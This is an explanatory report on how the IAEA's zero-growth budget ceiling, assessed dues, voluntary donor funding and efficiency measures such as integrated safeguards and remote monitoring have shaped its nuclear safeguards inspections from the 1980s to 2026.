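Developing countries resisted moving money from other programmes to safeguards. Many of them took part in the IAEA mainly for its technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert advice on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They insisted that funding for this programme keep pace with funding for safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA spent 29% of its total resources on technical assistance and 30% on safeguards.

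This balance made any increase in safeguards more expensive. A State Department official told GAO that members would expect an equal increase in other areas, effectively doubling the cost. Donors also could not rely on others to pay their part, because the technical cooperation fund was voluntary and many members did not contribute their share. As a result, the United States provided about 32% of the money paid in for 1996, GAO reported.

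The way members divided the cost of safeguards added to the problem. The relief scheme that the IAEA is now phasing out shielded poorer members from part of that cost. In 1984 their contributions were still frozen at the amounts they had owed in 1976, and 36 other members paid 98.5% of the safeguards bill. Any increase fell entirely on those 36. If a full payer's base rate is r and the base rates of all the full payers add up to R, its share of each additional dollar was

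r / R

For the United States this was 25/90.14, or 27.7 cents. A shielded member paid nothing more.

If the IAEA had increased its safeguards budget by $10 million in the late 1990s, the United States would have owed $2.5 million at its base rate of 25%, or about $2.8 million with shielding. If members had matched the increase with $10 million for the technical cooperation fund, and the United States had kept providing 32% of that fund, the total American cost would have been about $6 million. The balance between safeguards and technical cooperation was therefore a much larger obstacle than shielding.

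Ending the relief would have raised little money. The shielded members paid about $470,000 towards safeguards in 1984 and would have owed about $3.2 million at their normal rates. But the arrangement meant that some states could ask for more while others would have to pay for it, and those paying in full included most of the governments that had imposed the ceiling.

Governments argued for years about how to change this. In 1984 the United States proposed that shielded members should pay a proportional share of future increases, while Venezuela wanted to keep their payments frozen. In 1985 Belgium suggested that the industrialised members should cover inflation, and that the nuclear-weapon states then paying for safeguards, together with the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics, should cover any real growth. It reasoned that these countries did not have to accept inspections of all their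 nuclear material. Full inspections there would have cost the IAEA another $75 million, and Belgium estimated that an inspected country spends at least as much on an inspection as the agency does. In 1990 Italy proposed that real growth should be covered by the members whose advanced nuclear industries gave them permanent places on the IAEA's Board.

Under the Belgian and Italian plans, a named group of countries would have paid for all real growth, which would have given them even more reason to oppose that growth. In May 1990 a working group agreed that every member had a duty to contribute and that poorer members deserved relief, but it left the details for later. In 1998, 95 members still received some relief.

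GAO proposed a narrower change in 1993. It wanted the IAEA to treat the cost of new safeguards obligations as unavoidable, like a rise in prices, and therefore eligible for an increase under zero real growth. If N is the cost of new obligations, the budget would have become

B′ = B(1 + a) + N

where B is the previous budget and a the price adjustment. The ceiling would still have applied to everything else. The State Department agreed and put the idea to the IAEA, but the Board did not accept it. GAO does not record who objected. Developing countries had reason to, because the change would have let safeguards grow without technical cooperation.

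The State Department was less willing to give up the ceiling itself. In 1998 GAO recommended that it reconsider its support for zero real growth at the IAEA. The department agreed to a review but warned that an exception could weaken the American position in other organisations. Congress also wanted to cap total assessed contributions, so more money for the IAEA would have meant less for another agency. At about the same time, the Geneva Group, which GAO described as 14 governments including Russia, was asking the IAEA to set clearer priorities. Some of the group's members wanted to end the balance with technical cooperation. After its review the US government decided against an exception, as GAO later recorded. By then it was applying the stricter policy of zero nominal growth to international organisations in general, although the IAEA's members still allowed its budget to rise with prices.

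### Did the ceiling hide Iraq's weapons programme?

In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its civilian nuclear facilities. The ceiling had by then been in force for six years. With a larger budget, the IAEA could have found the programme only if it had spent the extra money on looking in the right places.

The IAEA's plans suggest that more money would not have led it to look for secret nuclear sites. In July 1990, a month before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agency forecast the budget that safeguards would need over the next ten years. It prepared two versions, both based on the facilities and material that member states had reported. They covered visits, equipment, sample analysis and accounting, with no separate provision for finding secret sites. Even the more expensive version, which cost $11 million more in 1991,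 would have extended the same kind of inspection to more countries.

GAO (1993) likewise attributed the failure to causes other than money. It found that the IAEA had lacked the access, information, mindset and member support it needed to investigate Iraq's nuclear activities. It treated budget constraints as a separate problem that affected equipment and inspection goals. A State Department official quoted in the 1998 report said that governments had been reluctant to accept more intrusive inspections before Iraq's programme came to light.

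The IAEA was limited by a lack of information as well as by its legal authority. It could in principle request a special inspection at a place that a state had not declared, a right its Board confirmed in 1992 and 1993, but it first had to suspect a particular place. The agency had little information from outside its own inspections. Those inspections routinely checked that a country's declared material was still there, so an inspector who did the job perfectly could still have missed a weapons programme in another building.

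The ceiling was still in force in 1992, when inspections in North Korea suggested that the country had nuclear material it had not reported. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General requested access to more information and locations under the special inspection procedure. North Korea refused, and was still refusing at the end of the year despite repeated calls from the Board and the UN Security Council. The IAEA had found the signs of unreported material on a flat budget, but could not follow them up because it had no access.

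The ceiling may still have contributed indirectly to the failure over Iraq. An agency struggling to carry out its existing inspections has less reason to propose new ones, and a few analysts following Iraq's purchases abroad might have raised questions earlier. There is no direct evidence for this. If money played a part, it was probably small compared with that of the agency's limited access and information and its focus on declared material.

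### Stronger inspections for the same money

After Iraq, the IAEA's members wanted inspectors to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared material. In 1995 the Board approved measures the IAEA could introduce under its existing agreements, including environmental sampling, which can detect traces of uranium enrichment or plutonium separation on surfaces and in the air, water or soil. In May 1997 it approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear industry and access to more places. Each state has to accept the protocol separately.

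Members expected the new system to be cost neutral. GAO explains that this meant safeguards would cost about the same each year as before, adjusted for inflation, once the system was fully in place. It did not mean that the IAEA would recover the cost of introducing the system.

In May 1996 the Director General estimated that the new measures would cost about $34 million over six years from 1997, or between $5.3 million and $6.5 million a year. He said the IAEA could cut interim inspections at nuclear power reactors by two-thirds from 1999, and that the savings would cover the yearly cost by 2002. The German, Japanese, British and Chinese representatives told GAO that the IAEA might need more money in the short term, but that they expected later savings to offset it.

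The plan depended heavily on new technology. In 1995 the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring at 79 facilities could save $2.3 million a year in inspections. The equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and $1 million a year to run, so it would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Unattended measuring systems at reactors that refuel while running looked like a much better investment. They could save $2.9 million a year, and systems for eight sites would cost an estimated $1.35 million to install and about $200,000 a year to operate. If both technologies worked as planned, they would save about $4 million a year after running costs, which was less than the yearly cost of the reforms.

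Some of those savings were doubtful. If a remote camera failed, inspectors would have to visit and work out again how much material was there. They might also have to make short-notice visits to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. An official in the safeguards department told GAO that remote monitoring would reduce travel but might not reduce the number of inspectors much, because somebody had to analyse the data. Environmental samples cost between $2,700 and $4,000 each to analyse, and the IAEA had not decided how many it would take. The Additional Protocol would also give staff much more information to study.

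The IAEA also had to pay for the new measures before it could safely give up the old ones. American officials wanted it to test the new system for several years before dropping inspections that were known to work, and GAO agreed. The Canadian representative wanted to start planning immediately for fewer inspections at power reactors, so that the agency could concentrate on material that a state could use directly in a weapon. Both positions made sense, but the American one meant running both systems together for longer, and the ceiling provided no money for that.

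The IAEA had no long-term estimate of what the reforms would cost. GAO found that the agency had planned parts of the work but had not set out the total resources needed, a full schedule, or a way to judge when the new measures could replace the old. The head of safeguards said there was too much uncertainty, and that his department had concentrated on getting governments to adopt the Additional Protocol. The American ambassador in Vienna also thought early ratification mattered more than a plan. Other US officials feared a timetable would put pressure on the IAEA to drop old inspections to save money, whether or not the new measures worked.

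These were reasonable concerns, but the ceiling also gave the agency little reason to make an estimate. A high figure could have discouraged governments from supporting the protocol, and the agency had no prospect of receiving the money in its regular budget. The head of safeguards said that inspections under the protocol would depend on the money members approved. Since the IAEA would do only as much as it could afford, it could always claim to be implementing the protocol within its budget. Even the Geneva Group, whose members had insisted on flat budgets, complained that the 1999–2000 proposal did not explain how the agency would absorb the cost.

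The savings came more slowly than the IAEA had hoped. It had told the Geneva Group that as many as 50 states with nuclear programmes might adopt the Additional Protocol by the end of 2000, but only 21 states had brought it into force by August 2001, according to GAO. The agency was still working out how to combine old and new inspections at each type of facility. It now estimated that it needed another $28 million a year in its regular budget, about a third of the 2002 safeguards budget, to fully meet its safeguards responsibilities. The IAEA no longer expected savings alone to cover the shortfall, though the $28 million is not a measure of the error in its original estimate because it covered more than the new measures. In 2005 GAO found that the agency still had no systematic way to assess its long-term needs.

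The IAEA's budget for 2003 again kept to zero real growth. It listed $32.9 million of core activities across the agency that the regular budget could not fund, equal to 13% of the money for its programmes. Part of that sum was for new work to protect nuclear material against terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. The Board had approved this work on condition that voluntary contributions paid for it. The IAEA also told its members in the budget document that it already saw a "pressing need" for more money in 2004–2005.

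## Could efficiency and donors' money replace budget growth?

Efficiency and donors' money could replace only part of budget growth. More efficient inspections reduced the work at some facilities, and donors paid for equipment, laboratories and experts that the regular budget did not cover. But most savings did not grow with the workload, and the IAEA does not use donors' money to pay its inspectors. When it took on extra work in Iran in 2016, it had to move experienced inspectors away from other countries.

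### Fewer visits under integrated safeguards

If a state has only a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol and inspectors find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It can then apply integrated safeguards, which combine checks under both agreements and need fewer routine inspections.

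The saving comes mainly from allowing more time to detect a diversion. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state has to separate it before using it in a weapon. The IAEA normally aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, so inspectors visit every quarter. Once the agency is confident that the state has no hidden plant for separating plutonium, it can extend the limit to a year, which reduces the visits a reactor needs for this purpose from four a year to one.

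The IAEA first applied integrated safeguards in 2001 and by 2022 was using them in 69 states. A 2004 estimate put the saving at about 5% of inspection effort overall, and about 20% at reactors and the plants that make their low-enriched fuel. The overall figure is lower partly because the few enrichment and reprocessing plants take up a great deal of inspectors' time.

The IAEA can reduce its checking in a state only after it reaches the broader conclusion. This usually takes between four and ten years after the state accepts the Additional Protocol, and the agency does more checking during those years than before. It must also renew the conclusion every year. In 2022 it drew the conclusion for 74 of the 134 countries that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, GAO reported in 2024. It could not do so for Ukraine, where inspectors could not verify some material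 at one site because shelling had left too little power to lift a five-ton shield.

The IAEA has tried to save more through the state-level concept, under which it plans inspections around the ways a particular state could obtain material for a weapon. Officials from two member countries told GAO that this made inspections more efficient, but officials from another worried that the IAEA's judgements about individual states could be subjective. In 2018 Russia proposed that the agency stop developing new state-level plans unless the state concerned asked for one, but the General Conference left the proposal out of its resolution. Even if the concept saves money, it needs states' political support because it treats them differently.

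### Sending data instead of inspectors

Inspectors used to collect and review data on site from cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors. In 1998 the IAEA began using remote data transfer, a form of remote monitoring in which the equipment sends the data to the agency's offices. If the data show that nobody opened a store or moved material through a monitored area, inspectors have less to check on site and may not need to visit as often.

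The IAEA estimated that this saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. According to *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (Hibbs 2016), an inspector usually spends 80 days a year in the field, so the saving equaled the fieldwork of three or four inspectors. The saving is probably larger now. By the end of 2022 the IAEA was receiving data from 1,782 devices at 159 facilities in 32 countries, and the amount of data had more than tripled since 2016.

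A single complicated plant can use up a saving of that size. Japan is building a plant at Rokkasho to make reactor fuel from recycled plutonium and uranium. IAEA officials told GAO that the plant would probably need three inspectors present at all times, which would mean hiring eight or nine. The IAEA division responsible for the region has about 80 inspectors.

New technology can also take a long time to arrive. In 2007 the IAEA proposed an automatic system for checking cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants. It formally requested a prototype in 2013, and an American laboratory delivered one in February 2022. The system may eventually save many visits, but if the IAEA had budgeted for those savings in 2007, it would have been short of money for at least 15 years.

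Remote data transfer also helps where inspectors cannot travel. The IAEA used it to keep track of nuclear material during the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. A count of person-days saved does not include this benefit, because inspectors could not have made some of the visits.

### A statistical test of the savings

The first statistical test of these measures was a regression study published in 2024. A regression estimates how much one quantity changes when another changes and other factors stay the same. The study used yearly figures for 1980 to 2022 from the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements. The data begin in 1980 because the agency did not consistently report person-days before then. The author filled single-year gaps with the average of the years on either side but left longer gaps blank.

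The main model was

PDI = b₀ + b₁SQ + b₂ER + b₃F + b₄AP + b₅RDT + b₆IS + b₇XB + b₈Year + e

PDI is the number of person-days of inspection in a year. Four variables measure the workload: significant quantities of material (SQ), enrichment and reprocessing plants (ER), all facilities (F) and Additional Protocols in force (AP). Three more measure possible sources of savings: remote data streams (RDT), states under integrated safeguards (IS) and voluntary spending on safeguards (XB). The year accounts for any general trend, and e is the variation left unexplained.

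The author ran the full model, a version that best balanced fit and simplicity, and a version that kept only variables with a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Variable | Full model | Best balance of fit and simplicity | Significant variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | −176.4 | −177.7 | Large and negative |
| Additional Protocols | Positive, similar size | Positive, similar size | Positive, similar size |
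| Remote data streams | About +2.5 | About +2.5 | Left out |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Positive | Positive | Left out |
| Voluntary spending | Near zero, not significant | Near zero, not significant | Left out |
| Significant quantities | Not significant | Not significant | Left out |
| All facilities | Not significant | Left out | Left out |
| Year | Not significant | Not significant | Positive |

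Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. This was the largest saving in the study and the only one that matched the author's expectations. Remote data transfer was associated with slightly more inspection effort, even though the IAEA credits it with reducing visits. The author suggests that inspectors may have used the time saved for other field work. The IAEA may also have installed most of the equipment at facilities where the work was growing, which would produce the same result.

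The author repeated the test using the number of inspections instead of person-days. With all variables included, none of the three savings measures had a significant effect, and Additional Protocols were associated with fewer inspections rather than more. In a smaller model with only those three measures and the year, each state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections. That model explained little of the year-to-year variation because it left out growth in facilities and material.

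A saving of 176 person-days is too large to be typical. If each of the 69 states saved that much, the savings would come to about 12,200 person-days a year. In 2021 quarantine rules added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the field, a little over 14% of the total, which was therefore about 15,000 days. At that rate, the IAEA would have needed about 80% more fieldwork without integrated safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the 2004 estimate of 5%, even though more states have joined since. Many states also have too few nuclear facilities to save 176 days each.

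The data probably cannot separate the effects of the eight variables reliably, because there are at most 43 annual observations and several of the variables rose together. The model also omits the regular safeguards budget and the number of inspectors, although person-days reflect what the IAEA could afford as well as what it needed to do. A year with too few inspectors could therefore look like a year of greater efficiency.

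The estimates for integrated safeguards and the Additional Protocol also have to be read together, because every state under integrated safeguards has an Additional Protocol. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the protocol adds about as much inspection effort as integrated safeguards later remove. Inspecting the state would then cost roughly what it did before, with a stronger check for undeclared activities. That would match the cost neutrality the members had expected, but it would free little money for inspecting new reactors elsewhere.

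The study recommends lifting the zero growth policy so that the IAEA can hire and train the staff it needs to reach the broader conclusion in more states. It doesn't present efficiency as an alternative to a larger budget. It identifies 11 states with nuclear fuel activities that had an Additional Protocol but not yet the conclusion. At 176 person-days per state, reaching the conclusion in all 11 would save about 1,900 person-days a year, although the real figure would depend heavily on which states they were.

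### The work that person-days leave out

A person-day covers only an inspector's access to a facility, not travel, quarantine or the work of analysts and technicians. An inspector who spends two hours at a nearby reactor uses one person-day, as does one who travels for two days to spend eight hours at a remote site. Some of the people GAO interviewed expected small reactors on islands and in remote regions to take up more of inspectors' time, and person-days would show only part of that increase.

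Much of the work added since the 1990s takes place at headquarters. The Additional Protocol requires states to report on matters such as uranium mining, nuclear trade and research, and IAEA staff have to check those reports against other information. GAO noted in 2005 that the agency had begun developing the ability to evaluate all aspects of a country's nuclear activities. Specialists also have to analyze satellite images and environmental samples. If the IAEA replaces ten days of visits with ten days of analysis in Vienna, inspection person-days fall by ten but staff time stays the same, though the agency may save on travel.

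Some headquarters work falls when there are fewer inspections, because the IAEA plans supporting work, such as studying satellite images before a visit and analysing the samples inspectors bring back, in proportion to how often it inspects. A complete measure of efficiency would count all this time and check whether inspections still detected diversion equally well. The IAEA defines efficiency on the assumption that effectiveness stays the same, but person-days do not measure effectiveness.

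### Do the savings repeat?

Most of these savings recur every year but don't grow. If a reactor goes from four visits a year to one, the IAEA saves three visits annually. It cannot save another three, because only one is left. Under a flat budget, it has to find a new saving every year while keeping the old ones.

Suppose the workload grows by a fraction w each year and an efficiency measure permanently cuts the effort per unit of work by a fraction s. Growth uses up the saving after

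n = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + w)

years. If the workload grows by 3% a year, a 5% saving lasts less than two years. A saving of 20% lasts about seven and a half. To stay within a flat budget indefinitely, the agency would need to cut the effort per unit of work by 2.9% every year.

The IAEA's recent savings in administration and travel are small by this standard. In May 2026 the Group of 77 noted that cost-saving measures worth about €4.4 million from the previous two budgets would continue in 2026–2027. That is 1% of the regular budget, about a quarter of the €16.8 million gap that the nominal freeze created in 2026, and about an eighth of the gap in 2027. The savings probably cover less of the gap in practice, since the IAEA had already taken the measures when it calculated how much money it needed.

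High inflation can also cancel out years of efficiency gains. For 2023 the IAEA estimated that it needed a price adjustment of 9.9% to keep its purchasing power, and members approved 4.9%. That left the budget about 4.5% short of the estimated need. In percentage terms, the shortfall was nearly as large as the saving in inspection effort estimated for integrated safeguards in 2004.

### What the work in Iran displaced

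In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to verify the limits. The agency estimated that this would add about $10 million a year to its safeguards spending, according to GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). That was about 7% of the 2015 safeguards budget of $144.2 million.

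Voluntary contributions paid the full extra cost in 2016, but money alone could not immediately supply experienced inspectors. The IAEA planned to transfer 18 to its Iran office from other parts of the safeguards department, then hire and train more. Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported in June 2016 that the agency was about 20 inspectors short worldwide. At 80 days each, they would have provided 1,600 days in the field, nearly six times what remote data transfer had saved in 2010. Iran accounted for only part of the shortage, because the IAEA also had to replace retiring staff.

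The regression study puts the Iran office at over 250 staff, most of them moved from elsewhere in the department and not permanently replaced. That looks too high, since Hibbs reported that the IAEA had planned for 70 professionals, including 45 inspectors, and had filled about 90% of the posts. The larger number might include support staff or people who worked on Iran only part of the time, but it is not a reliable count of the inspectors that other countries lost.

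The inspectors in Iran also worked more days in the field, an average of 110 a year. Hibbs wrote that the demands of the Iran office had strained inspections elsewhere. Officials from some member states thought the quality of the agency's conclusions might already be suffering, and warned that its routine reports would not show this. Hibbs gives no example of a missed diversion, so the warning is best read as a concern about risk.

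The IAEA planned to use remote monitoring and experts paid by governments to cover possible staff shortages in other countries, according to GAO. The agency also relied on both to cope with ordinary growth, but remote monitoring that replaces a missing inspector in one country does not free an inspector to visit a new reactor in another.

From 2017 the IAEA intended to pay about $5.7 million of the annual cost of its work in Iran from its regular budget and leave about $4.4 million to donors. The $5.7 million equaled 4% of the 2015 safeguards budget. Hibbs explains that the agency wanted to protect this work from the whims of individual donors, and that many members were unwilling to contribute. But under zero real growth, the agency had to find the $5.7 million elsewhere in its regular budget.

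### Who pays the voluntary money?

Voluntary support for safeguards began as a way to develop technology. The United States set up the first national support programme in 1977, because the IAEA needed new equipment and methods but had little research capacity of its own. Members regarded the agency as an inspection body and preferred to do the research themselves. GAO reported that 23 countries and the European Commission had support programmes by January 2024.

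Every two years the safeguards department publishes a plan of what it wants to develop. It then sends specific requests to governments, which decide whether to accept them. A government can give cash or provide the work itself. Two Australian laboratories analyse environmental samples, for example, and Germany trains inspectors to work at enrichment plants. In 2022 the IAEA was tracking 410 requests, of which the United States had accepted 105 and China had accepted three.

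The support is substantial, but small compared with the regular budget:

| 2022, $ million | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for safeguards | 160.6 | About 40 |
| Voluntary cash for safeguards | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| Voluntary goods and services for safeguards | No total available | 13.1 |

The American contribution to the regular budget for safeguards is estimated from the 25% of the whole regular budget that the United States paid. Voluntary cash contributions made up about 15% of safeguards funding, and nearly two thirds of that cash came from the United States. The true voluntary share was larger because many governments also provided goods and services, whose value the IAEA does not track.

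The United States has long paid more than its base rate of 25% towards safeguards. Its reported share of safeguards funding was almost 40% in 1997 and over 34% in 2004. On the estimate above, it was about 31% in 2022. This suggests a gradual decline, but the figures may not count the same contributions. Adding American goods and services would raise the 2022 share, while adding those of other countries would lower it.

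In the 2022 financial year, the US National Nuclear Security Administration allotted $103.4 million to activities that supported safeguards indirectly, such as research at American laboratories and training for other countries. This was more than three times the $30.7 million of direct voluntary support. Some of the research produced equipment the IAEA later requested, but the IAEA could not choose which of its shortages the money would address.

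Voluntary contributions matter even more to the IAEA as a whole. According to the Group of 77, they made up 34.7% of total revenue in 2025. That figure covers every programme, including technical cooperation, so it does not mean that donors pay a third of the cost of safeguards. This reliance exposes the agency to changes in donors' plans. Voluntary contributions fell by 5.1% in 2025, or about €13 million, which accounts for most of the fall in total revenue from €724.1 million to €708.2 million.

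### Why donors do not pay for inspectors

The IAEA pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from the regular budget. Officials told GAO that the agency cannot rely on voluntary contributions for its core duties because they are not guaranteed. Donors can decide each year whether to give, but the IAEA has to train inspectors, may employ them for years, and would still have to inspect if a donor stopped paying.

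The rule also protects the agency's impartiality. A state would have good reason to object if a rival government were paying the inspectors who visited its nuclear plants. Even if the inspectors were fair, the state could cite their funding to dispute an unwelcome finding. Assessed contributions weaken that objection because every member pays a share and no member chooses which inspectors its money supports.

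Donors can pay for other things, including computer systems, equipment, training and temporary staff who are not inspectors. In 2022 their cash covered the salaries of 24 junior professionals and 35 cost-free experts, who are specialists the IAEA could not find among its own staff or afford from the regular budget. These people can design a better camera or analyse data in Vienna, but they do not add to the number of inspectors.

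Voluntary money can help pay for inspectors indirectly. If a donor buys a camera system for $1 million that the IAEA would otherwise have bought from its regular budget, the agency can spend that $1 million on inspectors' salaries. This works only while the regular budget still contains equipment costs that donors are willing to take over.

The division between inspectors and everything else is not always clear. Donors have paid for charter flights to take inspectors to and from Ukraine, which supports inspections without paying salaries. The arrangements for Iran are harder to reconcile with the rule. According to GAO, voluntary contributions were to cover all the work under the 2015 agreement through 2016, and the regular budget would cover the inspectors' costs only afterwards. GAO does not explain whether the transferred inspectors stayed on the regular payroll while donors covered the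 other expenses, or whether the IAEA treated the first year as an exception.

### Do donors have too much influence?

Donors have some control over what gets done because they can refuse a request. The IAEA sets its own priorities, but it also considers each government's interests and resources when deciding whom to ask. In the United States, a committee of four government departments and agencies decides which requests to accept. A project that interests an American laboratory may therefore go ahead before one that would save inspectors more time.

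Donors' influence over the IAEA's choice of tools matters because those tools affect what the agency can detect and at what cost. But this influence does not give donors control over the agency's findings. A government that pays for a new seal, for example, does not decide what inspectors conclude when they find one broken. The Group of 77 warns that relying too heavily on voluntary money could harm the IAEA's independence and effectiveness, but it gives no example of a donor changing a safeguards conclusion.

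The appearance of influence can also do harm. When Hibbs wrote about Iran in 2016, observers widely assumed that the United States would pay if nobody else did. He thought conspicuous American funding would reinforce many members' view that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was the concern of a few rich powers. Those members would then have less reason to pay for it themselves.

The reply is that important work would have stopped or started late without donors. Voluntary contributions let the IAEA begin verifying the Iran agreement without waiting for members to approve more money in the regular budget. In 2022 the United States gave $2 million for safeguards in Ukraine and provided environmental sample analysis worth $4.5 million. Refusing such help to avoid donor influence would have left the agency with fewer ways to detect a weapons programme.

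The IAEA has tried to reduce its dependence by finding more donors. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway set up support programmes between 2021 and 2023, the first new ones since 2013. The agency also signed agreements with seven organisations outside government, including research institutes and a Russian nuclear training academy. GAO did not establish whether any of these organisations gave money. More donors would make the loss of any one less serious, but the United States still provided most of the cash for safeguards in 2022.

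Voluntary money is well suited to developing a new camera or responding to an emergency, because the task has an end or the IAEA can wait if a donor withdraws. It is much less suitable for permanent duties such as the IAEA's nuclear security programme, which helps countries protect their nuclear material and facilities. GAO found in 2019 that the programme relied heavily on voluntary contributions and had not analysed ways to make its funding more stable. Safeguards inspections are better protected because assessed contributions pay for them, but a flat budget covers only a fixed amount of work. By 30 June 2025 the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA (2025).

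## When was the IAEA's ceiling lifted, and why did it return?

The IAEA's Board lifted the ceiling in July 2003, when it agreed to add $15 million to a regular budget of $245 million. By 2007, however, the Director General was again proposing a zero real growth budget, and in 2009 an American campaign for a much larger budget ended in growth of 2.7%. For 2026–2027 the members set a stricter limit than the old ceiling, freezing the budget with no increase for inflation, while the largest contributors were also paying their dues late.

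### The increase of 2003

The $15 million was the first part of an increase that would reach $25 million by 2007. The IAEA called the increase the first significant one in more than 15 years. Its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that this was the first budget in that time to start from real needs instead of a "preset financial ceiling". His full statement appears in the Acronym Institute's *Budget Breakthrough, Mounting Challenges* (2003).

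The budget would grow by 6.1% at first and by 10.2% in total. These increases were probably on top of inflation, although the IAEA did not say so. If they included inflation, the budget would have grown by about 2.5% a year over four years, less than the 2.7% price adjustment for 2003 alone, and ElBaradei would hardly have described that as the end of the ceiling.

Most of the increase was for verification, which ElBaradei considered the most underfunded programme. The later budgets fit his account. Safeguards had about 36% of the regular budget in 2003. By 2007 verification had a little under $145 million out of roughly $370 million, or 39%, according to Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei*. The dollar fell against the euro in those years, so only the shares can be compared. If verification had 39% of a $270 million budget at 2003 prices, it gained about $17 million of the $25 million increase.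 Its share in 2026 is still 39%, so members do not seem to have shifted much of the budget towards inspections since.

The $17 million gain was well short of the $28 million a year that the IAEA said in 2001 it needed for safeguards. ElBaradei welcomed the deal but warned that the agency's dependence on voluntary contributions would remain "unacceptably high", especially in safeguards, safety and security. He thought relying on this money made the agency less independent and made planning and hiring harder.

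### Why members agreed in 2003

The Board was dealing with three nuclear crises when it approved the increase. In the same statement, ElBaradei reported that looting at a nuclear store near Tuwaitha in Iraq could have dispersed at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds. He had just returned from Iran, where he pressed the government to answer open questions about its nuclear activities and to sign an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's verification work in North Korea had stopped the previous December, and the country was now reportedly reprocessing spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring. He called North Korea the most serious threat to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

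The crises cannot be the whole explanation, because members had kept the ceiling after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991 and North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors in 1993. One difference was that the IAEA had since given up its claim that savings would pay for stronger inspections, so governments could no longer expect the reforms on a flat budget.

The United States had also changed its position. A few years earlier it had reviewed its support for zero real growth at the IAEA and refused to make an exception. The Board reached its 2003 decision by consensus, so the United States must at least have agreed not to object. At a base rate of 25%, its share of the first $15 million was less than $4 million, a low cost for a government worried about Iran and North Korea.

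Which governments held out is less clear. ElBaradei acknowledged that the consultations had not been easy, which he attributed to members' different needs and priorities. He thanked the Board for agreeing on the budget and on a "package" of related issues, but did not say what the package contained. It probably included technical cooperation. In the late 1990s a State Department official had expected members to demand an equal increase elsewhere if the safeguards budget grew, and ElBaradei took care to describe the 2003 budget as balanced between the agency's regulatory and developmental work. Since verification received most of the new money in the regular budget, any compensation for developing countries may have come through the voluntary technical cooperation fund. The package may also have addressed the other long-running dispute, over the relief that poorer members received on their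 safeguards dues.

The increase that the Board announced ended in 2007, and no rule linked later budgets to the amount of material or the number of sites to inspect. Any further growth would need another negotiation.

### ElBaradei's warnings in 2007

For 2008 ElBaradei submitted a budget that nominally kept to zero real growth, with a separate category for "essential investments". Some governments still asked him to reduce it. In June 2007 he told the Board that the proposed budget did not come close to meeting basic needs and that the agency's safeguards work was "being eroded over time".

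ElBaradei's most specific complaint was that the IAEA's laboratories were full of outdated equipment and that the agency had to depend on a very small number of outside laboratories to analyse environmental samples. The agency expected to take more of those samples. Arms Control Today found support for his view from Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former Clinton administration official, and Andreas Persbo, who worked on verification at a research centre. ElBaradei also complained that 90% of the money for nuclear security came from unpredictable voluntary contributions.

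American officials took different views. In April the State Department had forecast a dramatic increase in safeguards work and accepted that the IAEA needed more money. In June a US official told Arms Control Today that the urgency of ElBaradei's case was "not proven". A government could hold both views if it expected the extra work to come later. But the IAEA needs several years to build laboratories and train inspectors, so if its budget rises only when the workload does, it won't have them in time.

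The members also could not agree on what stronger inspections should include. After President George W. Bush called for a special committee on safeguards in 2004, the Board set one up for two years. The IAEA's staff first suggested ideas such as better laboratories and more use of satellite images, and later offered 18 recommendations. The committee met six times but could not reach consensus on the list, and it ended in 2007 without recommending anything. A diplomat in Vienna said many states saw the exercise as political. It was harder to argue for a larger budget because members had not settled what the money would buy.

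### The pledge to double the budget

In 2008 a Commission of Eminent Persons, a group of outside advisers on the IAEA's future, called for a much larger budget. During his presidential campaign, Barack Obama promised to double it over four years. In 2009 his government led the push for an increase and was prepared to go well beyond 8% for 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*, but the Board agreed on 2.7%.

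Starting from a budget of 100, the three rates of growth lead to very different results:

| Growth per year | Budget after four years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as agreed for 2010 | 111 | 26 |
| 8%, the reported figure | 136 | 9 |
| 18.9%, as the pledge required | 200 | 4 |

Even 8% a year would have left the pledge far from fulfilled. The 2.7% was probably growth above inflation, since the governments that wanted it "nearer to zero" normally measured growth that way.

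Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were the most vocal opponents of a large increase, and wanted the IAEA to find savings first. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two co-chairs of the Geneva Group, now disagreed. The ceiling no longer depended on American support, because the other large contributors were willing to defend it.

The other members also had more to pay than the United States did. Growth of 2.7% to €318 million implies an earlier budget of about €310 million. Doubling that would have cost the United States about €77 million a year at a base rate of 25%, and the other members about €232 million. Obama could offer only the American share, and governments were facing a deep recession at the time.

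To save money, these governments proposed simplifying the checks in countries with a good record, which cost the IAEA some €121 million a year. This would have reduced the work in nearly every country that used nuclear energy, but it would also have meant treating states differently under a treaty that promises equal treatment.

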